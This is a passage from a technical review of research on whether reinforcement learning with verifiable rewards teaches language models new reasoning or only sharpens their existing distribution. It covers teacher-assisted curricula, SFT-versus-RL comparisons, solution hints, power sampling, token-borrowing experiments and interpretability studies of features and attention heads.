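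The experiments contradict the claim that RL never teaches a model to solve problems that the starting model cannot solve at a realistic budget. They show models learning to combine steps they already know, but none shows a model learning a basic step it lacked through RL. In Qu's study, models that knew only F never learned G through RL. Zhang and colleagues' models could not transfer long calculations to a setting absent from pretraining, and the bouncing-ball model failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

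### From small models to large ones

Most of the models in these experiments had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and their tasks had a few clearly separate parts. A large model has seen far more combinations in pretraining, which may leave fewer for RL to add. Zhang and colleagues observed this effect on a small scale. When problems near the top of the pretraining range made up 20% of the pretraining data, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share of such problems, the starting model was stronger, but RL added less.

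Some evidence comes from larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. Compared with RL on the original problems, this training raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Practicing combinations therefore still helps at a much larger size. However, these scores are averages over eight attempts, so they cannot show whether the models solved problems that the starting models could not.

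*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* measures coverage on ordinary mathematics, though with only 32 attempts per problem. The researchers first used SFT on puzzles to teach a 7-billion-parameter model reasoning steps, which raised its pass@32 on a hard olympiad-level set from 16% to about 23%. RL then linked these steps into longer chains of calculation and checking, and pass@32 rose by another 6 points, but the model also became less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack. When the researchers added a bonus for correct responses that were unlikely under the reference model, those habits returned and pass@32 reached 36%.

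## Supplying solutions the model never samples

When every rollout on a problem fails, RL alone can't show whether the network is unable to learn the solution or has just never sampled a correct response for training to reinforce. Researchers can test this by supplying full or partial solutions from outside the model. If the same network then solves more problems, it had the capacity to learn them.

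### A curriculum near the model's limit

Cai and colleagues combined a few teacher-written solutions with ordinary GRPO. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least three of which had already been fine-tuned. Each round of training had three steps:

1. **Grading.** The model attempted each training problem up to 256 times, under each of three random seeds. The average position of the first correct answer set the problem's difficulty. "Frontier" problems took 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems took more than 256.
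2. **Teaching.** A teacher model wrote solutions to about 20 problems near the limit, some Frontier and some Beyond, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. The actual number ranged from 20 to 43 per round.
3. **RL.** GRPO then trained the model on a chosen range of difficulties. The researchers favored hard problems but kept enough solvable ones for some rollouts to earn a reward.

The researchers ran three rounds, grading the problems again each time. With the curriculum, average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Plain RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its individual results ranged from a loss of 18.2 points for Llama-3.1 on MATH500 to a gain of 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. With Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

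Across the five models, curriculum training led to solutions for 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems. The published totals imply that the models also failed on 38 problems they had solved before. One count is doubtful, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reportedly began with 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53. Without that model, gains still outnumber losses by 173 to 33, far more than chance would produce.

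### Dividing the credit between the teacher and RL

Cai and colleagues believe that the teacher introduces new reasoning patterns and RL makes them reliable. Their comparisons can't test this, because the curriculum differs from plain RLVR in its choice of problems as well as in its use of a teacher. They did not test the teacher's solutions without RL, or the curriculum without the teacher. The choice of problems may matter by itself, since in the overtraining study, training only on problems the model failed in all eight tries raised pass@256 on harder benchmarks without a teacher.

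The first round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that the model learned something more general than a set of solutions. It was trained on 25 teacher solutions, then with RL on only the 113 problems it had not solved within the limit. Afterward, the number of training problems it solved on the first attempt under all three seeds rose from 141 to 1,070. Twenty-five solutions could hardly have taught it how to solve hundreds of other problems. The teacher was instructed to check its work halfway through each solution and to include a second approach, so the model may have picked up those habits. But the researchers published no scores from between the teaching and RL steps, so it is unclear which step produced the gain.

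The model may also have learned to finish its answers sooner. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 78.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a much smaller distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 99.2% in as many attempts. Cai and colleagues do not report a length limit, but a tight one could explain the low score.

The plain RLVR runs also look weak. On MATH500, they raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 17.7% to 24.0%, while the same base model reached 74.4% in the run by Yue and colleagues. The curriculum's single-attempt score for this model is uncertain, since the paper gives both 63.9% and 46.1%. The experiment is good evidence that the whole recipe widened measured coverage, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher.

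### SFT and RL on the same problems

Wu and colleagues compared imitation with RL more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, both on problems from DeepMath-103K. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | SFT, pass@1 | RL, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | SFT, pass@256 | RL, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
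| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |

On Minerva and MATH-500, RL scored higher than SFT with one attempt per problem, but SFT scored higher with 16. On OlympiadBench, SFT raised pass@256 from 78.2% to 81.8%, while RL lowered it to 72.9%. RL's lead on AIME 2024 was a single problem.

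The two copies learned from different information. According to *DeepMath-103K* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote the collection's solutions, so the SFT copy probably imitated a much stronger model, while the RL copy learned only from whether its own answers were right. The result agrees with the distilled model's higher pass@k curve in the study by Yue and colleagues. It shows that a 7-billion-parameter network can reach wider coverage than it did in this RL run, but it does not show that RL could have found the same solutions by searching longer.

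### What a teacher has to supply

SFT on a strong teacher's solutions does not always widen coverage. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed the training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed in all 256 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on solutions to the rest by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when both models had many attempts.

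The fine-tuned model also lost some rare solutions. It failed 7 of the 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, while an RL-trained version of the same base model failed 3 of them. Imitation can therefore sharpen a model much as RL does.

DeepSeek's distilled version of this base model, trained on about 800,000 responses, did widen coverage. It solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and didn't improve with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only if it brings new knowledge. That may be right, but DeepSeek's model also had a different teacher and more than 25 times as many examples.

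A teacher can help without supplying complete solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used synthetic tasks to separate skills from facts. All four students rose from near zero to above 95% accuracy when they lacked a skill the teacher had, but none got much above 30% when they lacked facts the teacher knew.

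A teacher can improve a student without solving the training problems correctly. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher with further post-training improved its student using only problems that the teacher failed. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports that a distilled student and its base model can have nearly identical pass@k curves and still perform very differently after the same RL. A teacher can thus prepare a student for RL in ways that the student's pass@k before RL doesn't show.

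### Hints that the model does not imitate

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used solutions only to guide the model's search. They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. To each problem they added the opening of a human-written solution, where possible the shortest opening that let the model reach the right answer at least once. They then ran RL on an equal mix of problems with and without these hints. They rewarded the model for what it wrote after the hint, but never trained it to reproduce the hint.

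The table gives the percentage of these training problems solved without hints.

| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Plain RL | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| RL with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| SFT on hints plus the model's own correct endings | 5.1 | 24.5 |

The advantage of hints over plain RL is the clearest evidence here that exploration limits RL, because both runs used the same problems and reward. But the advantage is modest, as plain RL already made substantial progress. The starting model also had a 0.6% success rate when retested, so some of the problems were easier for it than 128 failures had suggested. On new problems from the HMMT 2025 competition, hints raised pass@16 from 63.8% to 67.5%.

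Hints made a larger difference when the researchers added 1,000 easier problems. Single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems was then 2.2% with plain RL and 14.0% with hints. The researchers attribute this to interference, meaning that training favors problems on which the model already earns rewards.

Making the model's sampling more random did not work as a substitute for hints. An entropy bonus and looser clipping both increased entropy sharply, but neither made many more problems solvable. Hints helped because they led the model to a point from which it could finish. The model then had to learn to reach a similar point unaided, and repeating parts of the hint seems to have helped. When told not to restate the hint, the model did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them.

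SFT on human solutions did worse than plain RL, so a correct solution is not necessarily a good one to imitate. The researchers suggest that human solutions differ too much from how the model reasons, and that copying them disrupts its existing abilities.

### RL on pretraining checkpoints

If a model can already find enough correct solutions, RL may widen coverage without outside help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* tested how early this becomes possible by applying RL to checkpoints saved while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL, which used no worked solutions, matched SFT followed by RL.

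RL after SFT brought no such gain in pass@32, but the SFT stage used only one solution per problem. SFT alone on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave higher pass@32 than either direct RL or SFT followed by RL. Varied demonstrations can therefore give the model solutions that its own search does not find.

The researchers also combined RL and SFT by computing an update from each at every step, using separate optimizers, and applying the average. This method had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint among methods that used one solution per problem, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of direct RL or SFT. They suggest that SFT supplies reasoning that rollouts rarely contain, while RL keeps the model closer to its original distribution.

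Several details make the direct RL results less general. The pretraining checkpoints were tested with eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models with none, so the scores partly reflect different prompts. Some early runs failed, depending on the random seed, and the published curves show the successful ones. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL lagged behind SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed that gap, but quadrupling the number of parameters did not.

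Other methods that combine SFT and RL should be compared with stronger baselines. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in many papers. The more serious bug discarded most of the gradient information in each batch. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2% for the best combined method.

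The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining included little mathematics (43.7% to 21.5%). After SFT, Llama began RL with an average reward of about 60%, while the combined methods began near zero. These scores measure accuracy, not coverage, but they show how demonstrations can supply successes for RL to reinforce.

### How far exploration explains the limit

The SFT and distillation results show that a network of the same size can achieve wider coverage than it usually does with plain RLVR. The experiment with hints shows that changing where the search begins can help a model learn to solve more problems through RL itself. Zhou similarly argues that distillation and search can widen coverage by changing which responses the model can learn from. Plain RLVR therefore seems limited largely by what the model samples, at least on problems it already has the knowledge to solve.

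Exploration explains only part of the difference between SFT and RL. Wu and colleagues' counts cover both methods on five benchmarks (all but AIME 2024). On these, SFT gained 97 problems that the base model could not solve and lost 46 that it could, while RL gained 45 and lost 110. Of SFT's net advantage of 116 problems, 52 came from gaining more problems and 64, more than half, came from losing fewer. The losses are a problem of retention, though better exploration might help RL rediscover some of the lost solutions.

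Missing knowledge is another limit. The digit-string models, for example, never learned a missing operation through RL. A teacher's solution may contain a fact or method that the student doesn't know and might not find with any practical amount of sampling. Qu and colleagues expect that hints may also fail on problems that require such knowledge, and that the model may then have to learn from the solutions directly.

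More sampling may not be enough even on problems the model can sometimes solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, runs with 5 and 64 rollouts per question reached similar final accuracy, including on a harder set of training problems. Feedback also matters. SFT gives the model a target for every token, while RLVR usually gives one reward for a whole response. On-policy distillation still trains on the student's own samples and changes only the feedback, yet students that had almost never produced a correct answer learned skills from it. Some apparent limits on exploration may therefore come from how little information a right-or-wrong reward provides about each attempt.

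## Recovering the gain without training, and what changes inside

If RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should match RL without any training. The sampler has less information, because RL training uses a checker to identify correct responses, while the sampler uses only the model's own probabilities. If it still matches RL, the base model must already tend to give correct responses higher probability than wrong ones. If it falls short, RL may still have only reweighted the base model's responses, but using information that the base model's probabilities did not contain.

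### Power sampling and low temperature

Power sampling draws a response y with probability

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where p(y) is the response's probability under the base model, the sum runs over all possible responses, and α is greater than one. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what can follow. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates the difference with two-token responses. The table shows a variant of that example, with α = 4.

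| Response | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The base model starts with *a* 40% of the time and with *b* 60% of the time. Low temperature makes *b* even more frequent, so *ab*, the most likely complete response, becomes the rarest. Power sampling favors *ab* because it compares the probabilities of complete responses, and *b*'s probability is split between two of them.

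*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction factor that separates power sampling from low-temperature sampling. Power sampling multiplies each candidate token's low-temperature weight by the sum of p(completion)^α over all the completions that could follow it. In the example, a has only one completion, so its factor is 1. The two completions of b each have probability 0.5, so its factor is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125. The resulting weights are 0.4⁴ × 1 = 0.0256 for a and 0.6⁴ × 0.125 = 0.0162 for b, so a is more likely to be sampled. In a mathematics problem, the factor is larger for a step with one likely continuation than for a step with many unlikely ones.

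Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for real responses, because the sums run over too many possible texts. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
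3. The new version replaces the old one with probability min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)]), where q is the probability of producing that version by rewriting from the chosen position.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model writes the next block and the process repeats.

The q terms keep the algorithm from favoring a version just because the model often proposes it. With enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution. The method needs no checker or training, but it is slow. For responses of 679 tokens, the average in one test, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier grows with length, so a response of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times as many at the same settings.

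### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
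| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, recovering about 86% of the gain. It also kept the variety that RL tends to lose. With many attempts per problem, its coverage on MATH500 (the share of problems solved at least once) matched that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under ordinary sampling, while the GRPO model's coverage leveled off below both.

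These results support the sharpening view, but most of the improvement came from low temperature alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature added 19.4 points on MATH500, and power sampling added another 5.8. The wins on HumanEval are weaker evidence because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The Phi comparison is weaker still, since GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming.

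The GRPO models' responses also hadn't grown much longer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average response on MATH500 went from 600 to 671 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can nearly match a short RL run on moderately hard problems, but it does not test runs in which a model learns to write much longer chains of thought.

### Why power sampling works

Sharpening helps only if likelier responses are more often correct. Tomihari and Sato make this precise by showing that, as α increases, average accuracy on a question changes at the rate

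Cov[ r(y), log p(y) ],

where r(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the covariance is over responses drawn by power sampling. In the two-token example, sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to 61% if ab is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 19% if ba is correct. As a control, the researchers applied power sampling to a network with random parameters. The text it wrote became more likely under that network, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

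They also reran the MATH500 test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary sampling, 68.3% at low temperature and 71.4% with power sampling. A simpler method reached 75.6% by drawing four responses at low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss explain why such a simple method can compete. They found that the published samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high α, Karan and Du's algorithm accepts or rejects a rewrite almost entirely by whether it is likelier than the current text, so it amounts to a search for likely text. Power-SMC, a faster sampler, extends many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly drops the less promising ones. In one run with 64 partial responses,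 the final responses had only six distinct beginnings among them.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder search. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most likely and replaced the other 12 with copies of those four. This scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

To test whether approximating the power distribution more closely would help, they fine-tuned models to imitate it directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached only 43.6%, below the 46.6% it scored with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses. Longer responses tend to have lower probability, so the power distribution favors short ones. The imperfect samplers seem to do well partly because they never reach that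 distribution.

The critique's accuracy comparison includes neither Karan and Du's sampler nor a GRPO model, so it cannot show how much of RL's gain the cruder search recovers. It also doesn't refute the main implication of Karan and Du's results. Choosing likely text uses no reward, whether or not the choice follows the power distribution, and it picks out many correct responses on MATH500. Ji and colleagues use a method that estimates the correction factor by trying out continuations of each candidate token. They likewise report that it matches or beats GRPO in several settings, and that it is more than ten times as fast as the original sampler.

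### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test on problems that call for longer responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They removed training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. With 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens, RL raised average single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

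On MATH-500, power sampling improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. These improvements are smaller than Karan and Du's partly because ordinary sampling in this study already used a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling made Qwen3-4B-Base answer correctly more often, but it didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

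Power sampling did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. Across all 120 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling, and 11.7% when it always chose the most likely token. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored lower with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Long responses seem to cause part of the trouble. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that never gave a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favors likely text can get stuck in it. The researchers also allowed much longer responses but kept 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so the sampler had more text to handle with the same number of rewrites. More rewriting might help, but the critique by Talwar and colleagues gives little reason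 to expect that a closer approximation of the target distribution would.

The AIME result is therefore evidence against a simple form of the sharpening view, in which RL only strengthens the base model's existing preferences. It is not evidence against reweighting in general, because a reward can raise the probability of a correct response that is among the base model's less likely ones, even though power sampling would lower it.

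### Borrowing a few tokens from the RL model

The researchers next asked which of the RL model's choices the base model was missing. Their method, RL-Replace, runs both models on the same text and compares their most likely next tokens at each step. It uses the RL model's token if the two differ, and otherwise samples the next token from the base model.

This method borrowed about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of RL's gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered all of the gain for Qwen3-4B and almost 90% for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found that a few borrowed tokens recover most of RL's accuracy, and they used the method mainly to test what those tokens contribute.

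A single token can matter, as in the problem of counting the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. Both families contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, while the RL model succeeded in 15 and RL-Replace in 10.

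One successful RL-Replace response had just added the families to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section heading, but the RL model's was "Wait", and the response went on to check for overlap. The base model wrote most of that check, so it could do it but had not been starting it.

The same kind of interruption does not always help. On the rhombus problem that Wen and colleagues used to show how flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer, a borrowed "Wait" led to a justified doubt about whether the diagonals had to lie on the axes, but the rest of the response still relied on that assumption and reached the wrong answer.

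The 4% figure can understate RL's contribution. It amounts to about 250 tokens per response, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from. These effects build up over a response, as small changes in token probabilities do. Average response length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504. The RL model also processes the whole text at every step to determine its preferred token, so the method uses much more of its computation than 4% suggests. The experiment shows where the gain appears in the text, but it doesn't measure how much the RL model had to learn to make those choices.

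### Opening words and reflective words

Every RL-Replace response on AIME began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, so the researchers forced the base model to begin with that word and then let it continue on its own. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of the other methods on the 120 AIME problems.

| Method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
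| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, plus the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| RL-Replace | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Forcing the model to begin its response with one word recovered about a third of RL's gain. This teaches the model nothing, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. The opening may lead the model to continue in the style of text that works through problems slowly, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because forcing the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

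The later tokens mattered more than the opening, adding a further 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the models disagree added only 1.5 points (third row of the table), so the gain did not come simply from RL-Replace no longer sampling at random in those places.

Most of the borrowed tokens look unremarkable. The researchers examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the changes replaced one ordinary word with another, as in a paraphrase. Words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. Some of the ordinary changes may have no effect on the outcome, but the researchers did not test them one by one.

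Inserting reflective words by a fixed rule hurt accuracy. When a rule forced "Wait" in place of certain section headings, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model itself writes "Wait" almost six times per response, so the word's frequency cannot explain the RL model's success, but when the model writes the word and what it writes next both matter.

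RL's changes to next-token probabilities are concentrated in a small part of the text, and the base model's uncertainty can be used to find where they are largest. The researchers trained a classifier to find these places using only measurements from the base model, such as the entropy of its next-token distribution. Given one token from the most-changed tenth and one from the rest, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% of the time on AIME 2024 and 98% on AIME 2025. But none of the methods that used only the base model could reliably choose a better token in those places.

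### Keeping both accuracy and variety

RL-Replace also tests whether a model has to lose diversity to become more accurate. In a separate, larger run, the researchers measured coverage with 256 attempts per problem. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Qwen3-4B, 256 attempts | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
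| Base model | 10.3 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 68.3 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 61.4 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
| RL-Replace | 19.0 | 67.5 | 27.2 | 72.5 |

For Qwen3-4B, the base model caught up with the RL model at 256 attempts, much as in the study by Yue and colleagues. RL-Replace scored 6.1 points higher than the RL model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

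Combining the RL and base models within each response worked better than choosing one model for each attempt, so RL-Replace's lead over the RL model does not come simply from having two models to draw on. In a control, a random 92% of attempts used the RL model and the other 8% used the base model. This matched RL-Replace on single attempts but solved only 61.5% of problems with 256 attempts.

An RL model's own coverage can therefore understate the value of what it learned. Its token choices helped solve more problems when the base model supplied the rest of the text. RL-Replace is not a practical method, because both models must run at every step. The result also does not show that the solutions were beyond the base model, which solved as many problems as the RL model when given 256 attempts. This suggests that the base model can make the necessary choices but makes them too rarely.

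### Following features through training

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined what RL changes inside the network. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction in that activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text on which it is strongest. Separately trained autoencoders produce different features, so the researchers trained a single one on activity from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, which let them follow the same 12,288 features through 600 steps of GRPO.

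The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the network's output. RL strengthened features associated with arithmetic symbols, mathematical notation and breaks between steps, and weakened features associated with the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

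The researchers then steered the starting model by adding the strengthened features to its internal activity while it wrote. They scored each response once for a correct answer in the required format and once for a correct answer in any format. The results are in percent.

| Model | Correct, required format | Correct, any format | Used required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
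| Starting model with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the effect of this short RL run, which was mostly a change in formatting. If RL had changed only how often the model used the required format, the first score would have risen to about 15% (27.5% × 53.3%). The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. The steering strength also mattered, since doubling it reduced the first score to zero.

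Longer training improved reasoning as well as formatting. The further 2,000 steps described earlier raised accuracy by about 11 points, counting correct answers in any format. Use of the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. Such a low starting figure suggests that this comparison is with the model before RL, not with the plateau from which training restarted. Either way, formatting improved far more than reasoning.

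Steering recovered little of the smaller gain. The researchers identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these from an RL model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features made almost no difference. But boosting the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active throughout a response in the RL model but faded in the starting model. RL may have taught the model to sustain an existing computation, which a constant change to its activations cannot reproduce.

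Worked examples in the prompt can also recover some of the gain without training, and they too recovered more of it on easier problems. In one of the study's comparisons, they raised the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, far below the RL-trained model's 61.4%.

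The features that RL strengthened looked similar in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but experiments that removed features gave clear results only at 1.5 billion. The tests also mostly used mathematics problems with a strict answer format, which left a lot of room for formatting to improve. The balance between formatting and other improvements would probably be different in a starting model that already used the required format.

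### Error representations and attention heads

Bangera and Gupta (November 2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in how a model represents mistakes. They followed an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters through 13 RLVR checkpoints, using only the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping an operation. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity.

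The probe worked about equally well at every checkpoint. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score for the added-3 errors stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a range smaller than the margin of error. The result was the same for the other two kinds of error. A different probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 when it used the activity at the final answer but close to chance when it used the activity at the reasoning steps.

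Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its reasoning. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that RLVR did not make these planted errors easier to detect inside the model. The model could still have become better at using the information it had about the errors. There was also little improvement to explain. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or about three problems out of 128.

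The first checkpoint came after 200 steps, by which point most of the changes in the feature study had already happened. A comparison that leaves out the starting model could therefore miss a large early shift.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, September 2025) reports that training produces new attention heads, but these heads were already in the network and training made them more important. An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another. Park, Jeong and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and estimated every 100 steps which heads contributed most to its behavior on AIME problems. They call a head "emergent" if it is in this group after training but was not before.

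SFT added many such heads, and most remained in the group until the end. Under GRPO, only a few heads joined at a time, and many later dropped out as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which RL tries out heads and keeps the useful ones. Some of the turnover may simply come from their method, which keeps a limited number of the strongest connections, so a head near the cutoff can enter or leave after a small change.

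The researchers also adjusted the strength of the GRPO heads in the starting model. Halving the strength of the heads found after 100 steps of training on GSM8K lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its MATH score from 56% to 63%. Weakening these heads should have had no effect if they did nothing before RL, so the result suggests that RL made more use of existing parts of the model, although the drop on AIME amounts to only three problems.

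Evidence that the new heads improve reasoning is mixed. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off several of the heads that distillation added lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of about one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, doing the same raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

None of these internal studies followed a model as RL taught it to solve a kind of problem it had consistently failed before. Researchers could do this with the nested string functions and Manufactoria puzzles, where they can observe when the model starts combining operations. They could then check whether features or heads that already handled single operations become connected, or whether the model develops a feature that was absent at every earlier checkpoint.

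## Whether trained models stay near the pretrained prior or approach the reward optimum

One simple prediction is that after a great deal of RL, a language model will still behave much as its pretraining text suggests, with some behaviors more common than before. Another is that it will behave in whatever way scores highest, however little that resembles the pretraining text.

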